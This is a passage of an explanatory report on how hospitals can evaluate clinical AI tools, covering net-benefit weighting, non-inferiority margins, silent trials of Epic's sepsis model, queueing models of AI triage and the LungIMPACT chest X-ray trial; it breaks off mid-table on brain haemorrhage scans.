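They tried the method on a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment for a random selection of arrested people. The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and 69.9% without seeing it, but seeing it did not reduce the judge's mistakes. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released. The clinical reader studies found the opposite ranking, which is a good reason to measure each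 new use separately.

The method assumes that seeing the tool's output in one case does not change a doctor's decisions in the next. This assumption fails if doctors learn from the tool, as the clinicians using AI Consult apparently did. The method also judges every decision by what would have happened without treatment, so it still counts a patient whom no treatment could help as one the doctor should have treated.

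### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

An AI-assisted workflow often finds more disease and also raises more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms a missed case is worth. Net benefit puts the two on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) ÷ number of patients

The weight *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the harm of one missed case. It can be calculated as *w* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. For example, a doctor who orders a CT scan for anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease accepts nine clear scans for each positive one, so *w* is 1/9. A doctor who acts at 5% accepts 19, so *w* is 1/19.

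Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease.

| | Current care | AI-assisted workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found | 40 | 44 |
| False alarms | 60 | 120 |
| Net benefit per 1,000, *w* = 1/9 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Net benefit per 1,000, *w* = 1/19 | 36.8 | 37.7 |

The tool finds four more patients but adds 60 false alarms, or 15 for each extra patient found. Whether that makes care better or worse depends on whether you think a missed case is worse than 15 false alarms.

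Counting every error equally also sets a weight (*w* = 1), which few people would defend for cancer. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a similar weighting in their measure. They identify the weights for which the data show that the AI helps, those for which the data show that it does harm, and those for which the data are inconclusive. This suits a hospital whose surgeons, managers and patients disagree about how much false alarms matter. Net benefit can also be the score in a comparison with current care, although it leaves out waiting times and staff workload unless someone adds them.

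### Better, or no worse

Some hospitals want a tool because it saves time, and hope only that accuracy won't suffer. A superiority test checks whether the new workflow is better than current care, while a non-inferiority test checks whether any shortfall is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. In Khosravi and Huo's terms, that margin is a threshold below zero, which their rule does not allow.

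Suppose current care finds 80% of cancers and the hospital sets a margin of five percentage points. A trial could end in any of these ways:

| Change in sensitivity (points) | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | +1 to +7 | Superior |
| +1 | −2 to +4 | Non-inferior |
| −2 | −6 to +2 | Inconclusive |
| −3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Non-inferior, yet clearly worse |

The inconclusive trial found no significant difference, but its interval includes a loss of six points, so it doesn't prove that the tool is safe, though a vendor might well present it that way. A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two workflows. The last row is a harder case, because the workflow passes although it almost certainly misses more cancers. That may be acceptable in exchange for halving the radiologists' workload, but the hospital should be open about the trade-off.

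The non-inferiority margin should depend on how much patients could be harmed. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, 600 of whom have cancer, a five-point drop in sensitivity means 30 more missed cancers every year. The margin should also reflect how much the current safeguards contribute. If a second reader raises sensitivity from 74% to 80%, a six-point margin would let a tool pass even if that whole gain were lost. A common approach is to preserve at least half of the gain, which here gives a margin of three points. Researchers need to set the margin before they see any results, as the MASAI screening trial team did.

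Narrower margins require larger trials. If both workflows really find 80% of cancers, a trial needs about 1,000 women with cancer in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss. Halving the margin raises that number to about 4,000, so researchers have a strong incentive to choose a wide one.

A series of "no worse" decisions can also lower quality. Suppose a hospital replaces its workflow five times, and each replacement is two percentage points less sensitive than the last. If each is compared only with its predecessor, with a margin of three points, all five could pass while sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Updates to a single software product can have the same effect. Comparing each version with the original baseline would expose the problem at the second replacement, which is four points less sensitive than the original. The hospital therefore needs to keep its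 original measurements, and ideally the cases behind them.

### Whether AI alone belongs in the comparison

Requiring a workflow to beat the AI alone makes most sense if the hospital could let the AI work alone. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that this may soon be possible. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They think language models already outperform doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they argue, a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse.

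Two of the essay's authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have a financial interest in AI. Neal runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. Vinay Prasad finds the essay's central claim entirely plausible, but replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend.

Much of the argument relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines whether the usual study design partly explains why the pair did worse. People who learn the right answer after each case can work out when to trust the AI, but without that feedback they have little basis for deciding.

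According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. In Khosravi and Huo's chest X-ray results, however, the model beat assisted radiologists in all four settings. Neither finding establishes how AI alone would compare with doctors on a particular hospital's scanners and patients.

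Critics also object to the choice of cases. The physician Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will often do better than doctors when it is given "a curated set of facts", but doubts whether patients can supply those facts. He cites an Oxford study in which laypeople who described a case to a model got much worse diagnoses than the model produced from a written clinical summary.

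Emanuel and co-author Baker-Butler answer that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache" of a patient's life became a "bad headache". They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and made better treatment recommendations than doctors who saw both the patient and the AI's advice. That is a good answer to the claim that AI wins only on prepared cases, but the study compared recommendations, and better recommendations do not always lead to better health. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, describes a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

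Other replies concern work that the tests leave out. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. Wachter compares doctors with doormen, who do more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not cause deaths, but doctors' mistakes do. Prasad adds that comforting a patient may not require an oncologist and that a nurse might do it better. If so, the realistic alternative to a doctor with AI is often a nurse with AI, and a hospital would have to test that workflow separately.

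Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, base their case on accountability. Treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine". Someone has to answer for that choice, and they argue that AI cannot. This is a strong reason to keep a doctor in charge of treatment, but it does not show that the doctor's review makes diagnoses more accurate. A hospital that accepts the argument can still measure how many diagnostic errors the review corrects and how many it introduces.

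The AMA, which represents doctors, also wants limits on that responsibility. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Wachter and Emanuel, despite their disagreement, have joined Alon Bergman in proposing that autonomous clinical AI be licensed, much as doctors are, according to Axios.

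For now, payment rules, regulation and liability law mostly assume clinician supervision. A hospital should still measure the AI alone, because a large gap between it and the assisted clinicians means that staff are losing some of the tool's value. But that gap is a poor reason to drop the tool when the hospital cannot use the AI unsupervised. In the melanoma setting above, assisted doctors scored 0.021 below the model but 0.084 above unassisted doctors. If that result held up in practice, a clinic that returned to unassisted reading because its doctors trailed the model would lose the 0.084 gain.

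## Running the tool on local patients without showing its output

A hospital can use a silent trial to find out how accurate a tool is on its own patients without changing their care. It runs the tool in the background on live data and hides the output from the staff who treat those patients. Because clinicians work as usual, the trial also gives the hospital an up-to-date status quo baseline. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list other names for silent trials, including silent evaluation and shadow trial, and call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap.

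### How a silent trial works

Between March and August 2024, the Mass General Brigham health system silently tested a sepsis model at its nine hospitals before considering whether to use it. The model comes from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) analysed 198,494 hospital visits in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

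The hospital first connects the tool to its live data feed. At Mass General Brigham, the team matched each of the model's inputs to the equivalent item in the local records, and the model then scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A live feed shows how often inputs are missing and how long the output takes to appear. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a September 2026 article, recommends recording both, along with how often the model cannot handle a patient.

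The record system stored the scores where clinicians could not see them. If even a few doctors can see them, their decisions no longer show what would have happened without the tool. The hospital also has to decide what researchers should do if they notice a high score for a patient still on the ward. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a 2026 study in Britain's National Health Service, avoided this problem by reviewing the outputs only afterwards.

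The tool must stay the same throughout the test, because if a vendor updates it halfway through, the results will combine the performance of two different versions. Mass General Brigham trained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits from early 2023, then kept the version and settings fixed.

Researchers then compare the scores with what happened to the patients, and with what clinicians did and when. Dutta and colleagues used three common definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and the same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

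Results also need checking by subgroup. Under the definition used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure included emergency patients who went home, who made up about two-thirds of visits and were mostly easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Performance can also vary by age. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) silently tested the same product, without local training, at three Boston-area hospitals. Among patients without sepsis, almost a third of those over 69 would have set off an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. But the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases in patients under 34. Few studies check for such differences. Xu and colleagues found subgroup or equity analyses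 in only 20 of the 275 publications they reviewed.

The length of the trial depends on how quickly cases accumulate. Mass General Brigham saw about 240 sepsis cases a week, roughly the number needed to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. But its two smallest hospitals had only 102 cases combined in the whole trial.

Before it looks at the results, the hospital should write down what the tool must achieve to go live. For a sepsis tool, it might require that:

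- the tool flags at least half of all cases before clinicians act, typically by an hour or more;
- no nurse gets more than two alerts per shift;
- sensitivity in every large patient group is within ten points of the average.

These numbers are illustrations, and each hospital has to choose its own. A tool that meets the hospital's numbers is ready for a small pilot. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) recommends that a person approve the tool's actions during the pilot and that staff have a tested fallback.

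### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The study was retrospective, but the researchers excluded stays in which staff could have received alerts, so it came close to a silent trial.

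Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those flags were right. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%).

The researchers also examined what the model could have added to current care. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. At most, acting on every alert could have brought timely antibiotics to those 183 patients, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one.

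In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

### When a model reads the doctors' orders

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a second Michigan study, examined 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues took each patient's highest score before a cutoff, and compared several cutoffs. The strictest was the first sign that clinicians suspected or were treating sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness).

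| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model's alerts at that stage were no better than chance. About 5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, about the same as the rate among all patients.

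A model can score well in the first two rows by picking up what clinicians already suspect. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 10:00 and orders a blood culture, then antibiotics at 10:30. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so its score jumps at 10:45. At 11:30 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is counted as 45 minutes early against those criteria, even though its score rose 45 minutes after the doctor ordered the blood culture.

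Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. It does most harm to the patients who most need a warning, those whose sepsis nobody suspects, because their doctors have placed no orders for a model to use. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor and co-author of the study, said in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that doctors still miss many patients with sepsis.

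Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because any model has less data to work with early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, having less data could account for more than half of the drop in Epic's model. For a hospital, the cause matters less than the fact that Epic's model gave no useful warning before clinicians acted.

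### Lead time

The fair test of timeliness is lead time, which is how long before clinicians recognised or treated a problem the tool flagged it:

lead time = time of clinicians' first action − time of the tool's first flag

A warning can speed up treatment only if treatment has not already begun. Timing a tool's warnings against the moment a patient meets a formal definition can greatly overstate how early they come. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. Real treatment may start later than that, because sepsis is harder to spot on a busy ward than in a case description, but a tool that warns three hours before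 the patient meets the definition could still warn after the doctor has started antibiotics.

The median lead time covers only the patients whom the tool correctly flagged, so it needs to appear next to the sensitivity. Doctors order some lactate tests routinely, before they suspect anything, and counting those orders as recognition understates the tool's lead time.

Patients whom nobody treats are a harder problem. When researchers compute Sepsis-3 from records, they usually require both a culture and antibiotics, so a correct flag counts as a false alarm if everyone missed the patient's sepsis. A hospital can find some of these cases by having experts review a random sample of flagged patients who received no treatment.

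### The second version

Epic rebuilt the model and released version 2 in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

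Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, before Sepsis-3 criteria met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
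| AUC, before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median hours ahead of Sepsis-3 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median hours ahead of first order | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2 is a large improvement. It beat version 1 at every site and kept nearly all its accuracy when only predictions made before clinicians' first order were counted. In Oregon, though, two-thirds of the apparent lead disappeared. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

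Only version 1 ran silently during the test, because staff were already receiving version 2's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a sepsis case, which would make version 2 look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small. The researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count result, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

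The silent trial at Mass General Brigham is weaker evidence against leakage than it first appears. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. But for Sepsis-3 they had already set the onset at the first culture or antibiotics, so leaving out predictions made after those orders could hardly change the result. When they used the first lactate order as the cutoff instead, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a measure combining sensitivity and positive predictive value improved.

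### From alert rate to a nurse's shift

An AUC based on each patient's highest score also doesn't show how often the tool interrupts people, because a patient who sets off ten false alerts during a stay counts as one false positive. Tuttle and colleagues scored their hidden predictions by hospital stay and found an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

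Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alert, which then silenced the correct alert that followed.

Hospitals need to convert such rates into work for particular people. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from version 1, with a maximum of one per patient per day. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, 9% of patients set off an alert on a given day. Three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the figure was 21%. The calculation is:

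alerts per nurse per shift = patients covered × daily alert rate × (shift hours ÷ 24)

During a 12-hour shift, a ward nurse might look after five patients, while a single response nurse might receive every alert in a 500-patient hospital.

| | Alert rate 9% | Alert rate 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse, 5 patients | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Response nurse, 500 patients | 22.5 | 52.5 |

The ward nurse gets an alert every four or five shifts at the lower rate and every second shift at the higher one. If each alert takes ten minutes to assess, the response nurse spends 3¾ hours per shift on alerts at the lower rate and 8¾ hours at the higher. The tool could therefore take up little of a ward nurse's time or most of a response nurse's shift, depending on who receives the alerts.

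Average alert rates also understate the load in the busiest departments. At the Tufts hospitals, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay crossed the threshold, compared with less than 3% later, so emergency nurses would get far more than their share of alerts. Without the cap of one alert a day, a model that updates every 15 minutes could alert up to 48 times per patient in a shift. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

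### What a silent trial cannot show

Silent trials can measure some parts of the workflow, such as how quickly the output would arrive and how many alerts staff would get, but researchers often report only how accurate the predictions were. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, where researchers hid a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 and used them to calculate accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1 score.

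Reviews suggest that this kind of evidence is still limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) included only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development. Silent and similar studies were one of five groups, and the review describes this stage of testing as conceptually unsettled. Xu and colleagues' review found that only a small share of publications included workflow measures, but it covered clinical AI of all kinds, so this finding is only a rough guide to silent trials.

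A silent trial cannot show whether staff would look at an alert, agree with it or act on it. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) makes the same point about workload and reporting times, which a hidden tool cannot reduce. The median warning time at the Tufts hospitals was two hours, and a nurse could spend much of that trying to reach a doctor. However, MetroHealth reported that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the first version's alerts.

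Staff may also change their habits once alerts appear. Nurses might check flagged patients more often or unflagged ones less. Those changes alter the data the model uses, so its accuracy in use can differ from its accuracy in the silent trial even before patients or treatments change. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing the effect of live use separately, with randomisation where possible.

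## Whether faster flagging makes care faster

A CT scan that shows bleeding in the brain can wait behind a dozen routine scans before a radiologist opens it. Triage software analyses each scan as soon as it is taken. If the software detects signs of an urgent condition, it moves the scan up the reading list or alerts the radiologist. The FDA authorised the first product of this kind, for stroke, in 2018. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency had cleared more than 87 by November 2025.

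A hospital can check how accurate the flags are in a silent trial, but how much sooner patients get care also depends on the length of the reading list and on what happens after the report.

### Reordering a reading list

In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled the reading list with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their model, scans arrive at random and a radiologist reads them. The average arrival rate divided by the average reading rate is the traffic intensity, or load. At a load of 0.8, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time.

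Without the software, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. With one radiologist, the mean wait is:

mean wait = read time × load ÷ (1 − load)

If a read takes 10 minutes on average and the load is 0.8, the mean wait is 40 minutes. The wait is this long, even though the radiologist is idle a fifth of the time, because scans often arrive in bunches and some take much longer than 10 minutes to read.

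The software splits the list in two. The radiologist reads all flagged scans first, and breaks off an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. The size of the priority group depends on the tool's accuracy and on how common the disease is:

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10% of patients have the disease and the tool has 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. It flags 19.4% of scans, about half of them wrongly. Flagged scans compete only with one another, so they wait as if the radiologist had a load of 0.194 × 0.8, or 0.155:

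wait if flagged = 10 × 0.155 ÷ (1 − 0.155) = 1.8 minutes

An unflagged scan has to wait for the scans already ahead of it and for any flagged ones that arrive in the meantime:

wait if unflagged = 10 × [1 ÷ ((1 − 0.155) × (1 − 0.8)) − 1] = 49.2 minutes

The tool flags most diseased patients but misses a few, so their mean wait is a weighted sum:

mean wait of diseased patients = sensitivity × wait if flagged + (1 − sensitivity) × wait if unflagged = 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2 = 4.2 minutes

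Diseased patients therefore wait about 36 minutes less on average, although the one in twenty whom the tool misses waits about nine minutes longer. The mean wait for all patients is still 40 minutes, because the software changes the order of the scans but not how fast the radiologist reads them. Of every 1,000 patients, 194 wait about 38 minutes less and 806 wait about nine minutes longer, so the total time saved and the total time added are both roughly 7,400 minutes.

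The paper's text gives the saving at this load as "about an hour", which can't be right because patients waited only 40 minutes on average to begin with. A figure caption in the paper gives roughly 36 minutes for almost identical settings (88% specificity), which agrees with the calculation above. By the same formulas, saving an hour would require a load of about 0.87.

How busy the department is matters most in the example. Only that changes in the table, while the tool and radiologist stay the same. Times are in minutes.

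| Load | Mean wait without the tool | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Average gain for diseased patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 49 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 2 | 111 | 82 |

A quiet department gains little from faster flagging because its patients hardly wait. In a very busy one, diseased patients wait over an hour less, but those the tool misses wait 21 minutes longer than before. Thompson and colleagues also found smaller gains with two radiologists than with one. Lowering the tool's threshold helps only until false alarms fill the priority group, since a tool that flagged every scan would give none of them priority.

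Researchers at the University of Chicago and the FDA found the same pattern in a study of more than 11,000 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After the hospital introduced triage software, average turnaround time during working hours fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*. Outside working hours, when the department was less busy, the drop from 44.8 to 42 minutes was not significant. If other changes at the hospital contributed to the improvement, they would have had to act mainly during working hours.

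### Patients the software does not look for

In the 2023 model, everyone is either healthy or has the one disease that the tool detects. A real reading list includes other emergencies. Mastrianni and colleagues, also at the FDA, simulated a list of brain scans from patients with one of three urgent conditions: a blocked large artery, a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding under the brain's outer lining) or a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain's surface). The simulated department had triage tools for only the first two. Patients with those conditions waited less, while patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer, except those whom the subdural haemorrhage tool moved up by mistake.

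In the worked example, a patient with an urgent condition that the tool doesn't look for would usually wait 49 minutes instead of 40. A study that measures waits only for patients with the tool's target disease would miss this delay. Adding a tool for that condition helps those patients but makes everyone still unflagged wait longer. The simulation has a single radiologist, which makes both the gains and the delays as large as they could be. Nobody has yet checked its results for several tools against a real department.

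The time saved also depends on whether radiologists interrupt their current scan to open a flagged one. Some prefer to finish first. If they did so in the worked example, flagged scans would wait about nine minutes instead of two, and the average time saved for diseased patients would fall from 36 minutes to 29.

Changes in reading speed have much larger effects. If the radiologist spends an extra minute on each scan checking the tool's marks and dismissing false ones, the average read takes 11 minutes, the load rises to 0.88 and the mean wait doubles to 81 minutes. Patients with disease still wait only about seven minutes, but unflagged patients wait about 100. An accurate tool would then have made care much slower for most people on the list. If the tool instead saved one minute per scan, the mean wait would fall to 23 minutes, even without reordering the list.

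*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) tested AI triage, which reorders the worklist, together with a tool that drafts reports at a Singapore hospital. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual order, then read them again at least four weeks later with both tools. The median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Mean turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes, and by about 90% even for normal X-rays, which triage alone would have delayed.

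The real gain is probably smaller. The first readings were part of live work, while the second used a saved set of X-rays that the radiologists had already seen. Sridharan and colleagues also started the clock when the radiologist began the session, so the figures don't measure how long individual patients waited. The study did not assess accuracy, which matters because normal X-rays took a median of only 12 seconds.

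### LungIMPACT

Thompson and colleagues then estimated the health benefit of the time saved, using a finding that 3.9% of stroke patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they were treated. The estimate assumes that each minute saved on the reading list brings treatment forward by a minute.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that tested a similar assumption for lung cancer. Between July 2023 and December 2024, five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England ran software called qXR on the chest X-rays of adults referred by their family doctors. The researchers randomly assigned weekdays at each site to use AI priority or not. On priority days, the software sent an alert to the reading list for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that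 staff could report it immediately. On other days, X-rays stayed in their usual order. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer.

| Median time from X-ray to | Priority off | Priority on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, for any reason | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
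| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. The median wait for a CT scan is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many patients had a scan months later for unrelated reasons.

The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the 46-day wait for a diagnosis. Even an instant report would have shortened that wait by only two days, unless it changed the steps that followed. Under NHS guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had a scan within 72 hours, 241 with priority on and 236 with it off, and only 172 had one the same day. On priority days, a quarter of the reports took more than 93 hours, though many of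 those X-rays were probably normal.

The researchers attribute this to reports coming too late to change the patient's route through the hospital, and to trusts lacking the capacity to report immediately and arrange follow-up tests. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." The next steps he listed were telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting.

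About 3.4% of patients on priority days had a CT scan within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on other days, which may reflect a small effect further along the care pathway. Comparing median waits only among patients who had a scan hides this difference. Testing this difference was not part of the trial's plan, and diagnosis was not clearly faster on priority days. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, so a gain of about a week is still possible.

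The 13-hour gain in reporting may overstate the improvement. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from priority days and ordinary days could be waiting on the same list. An alert on Tuesday may have pushed Monday's X-rays further back, which would widen the gap between the groups without making the department faster.

LungIMPACT also can't show whether AI is better than no AI. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), staff had the software's findings for every X-ray, and the groups differed only in when the alert arrived. If those findings helped radiologists notice cancers, they did so in both groups.

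Of the 558 patients with cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI flagged as abnormal but a radiologist or radiographer reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for those whose X-ray both the AI and the human reader found abnormal. Moving the 53 X-rays up the list could not have helped, because the reader saw nothing wrong in them. Trusting the AI would not necessarily have saved each patient the 68-day difference, because tumours that a reader overlooks are probably harder to confirm, and the AI may have flagged something other than the cancer.

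Trusting every flag would also create a lot of unnecessary work. The AI and the report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, and experts reviewed 26,505 of them. They found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19% of those reviewed. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750, which apparently includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

### Immediate reports and same-day scans

An earlier trial at Homerton University Hospital in London gave good reason to expect that faster reports would help. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomly assigned half-day sessions to immediate or standard reporting, without any AI. In the immediate sessions, a specially trained radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left the department, while in the standard sessions a radiographer reported it within 24 hours. The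 median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without.

Reports were hardly any faster in the immediate sessions, with a median time of under an hour, compared with one hour in the standard sessions. The important difference was that patients in the immediate sessions were still in the building, and the hospital offered a same-day CT scan to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. Fifteen of the 49 patients with lung cancer in the trial had a same-day scan. In LungIMPACT, reports came 13 hours earlier, but most patients had already gone home, and the trial did not require hospitals to offer same-day scans.

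The 31-day gain comes from one hospital and 49 cancers, so it needs some caution. The researchers originally planned to measure time to treatment, but switched to time to diagnosis because the date of diagnosis is easier to define. Skipping the wait for a CT scan may not explain the whole gain, because the median wait for a chest CT in England in April 2025 was 15 days, about half the difference between the groups. But a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, so the comparison group was not unusually slow.

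The LungIMPACT researchers considered requiring an immediate review of every flagged X-ray, but decided that this would test a new way of working more than AI prioritization. That was reasonable for their question, but a hospital deciding what to buy would want to know whether AI adds anything once the hospital has arranged same-day reports and scans. Neither trial shows whether it does.

### Brain haemorrhage

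Bleeding in the brain looks like a better case for triage, because a patient can deteriorate within hours. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) measured how long 8,723 head CT scans at the University of Chicago waited before a radiologist opened them. The table gives the waits in minutes and leaves out scans whose location was not recorded.

| | Emergency | Inpatients | Outpatients |
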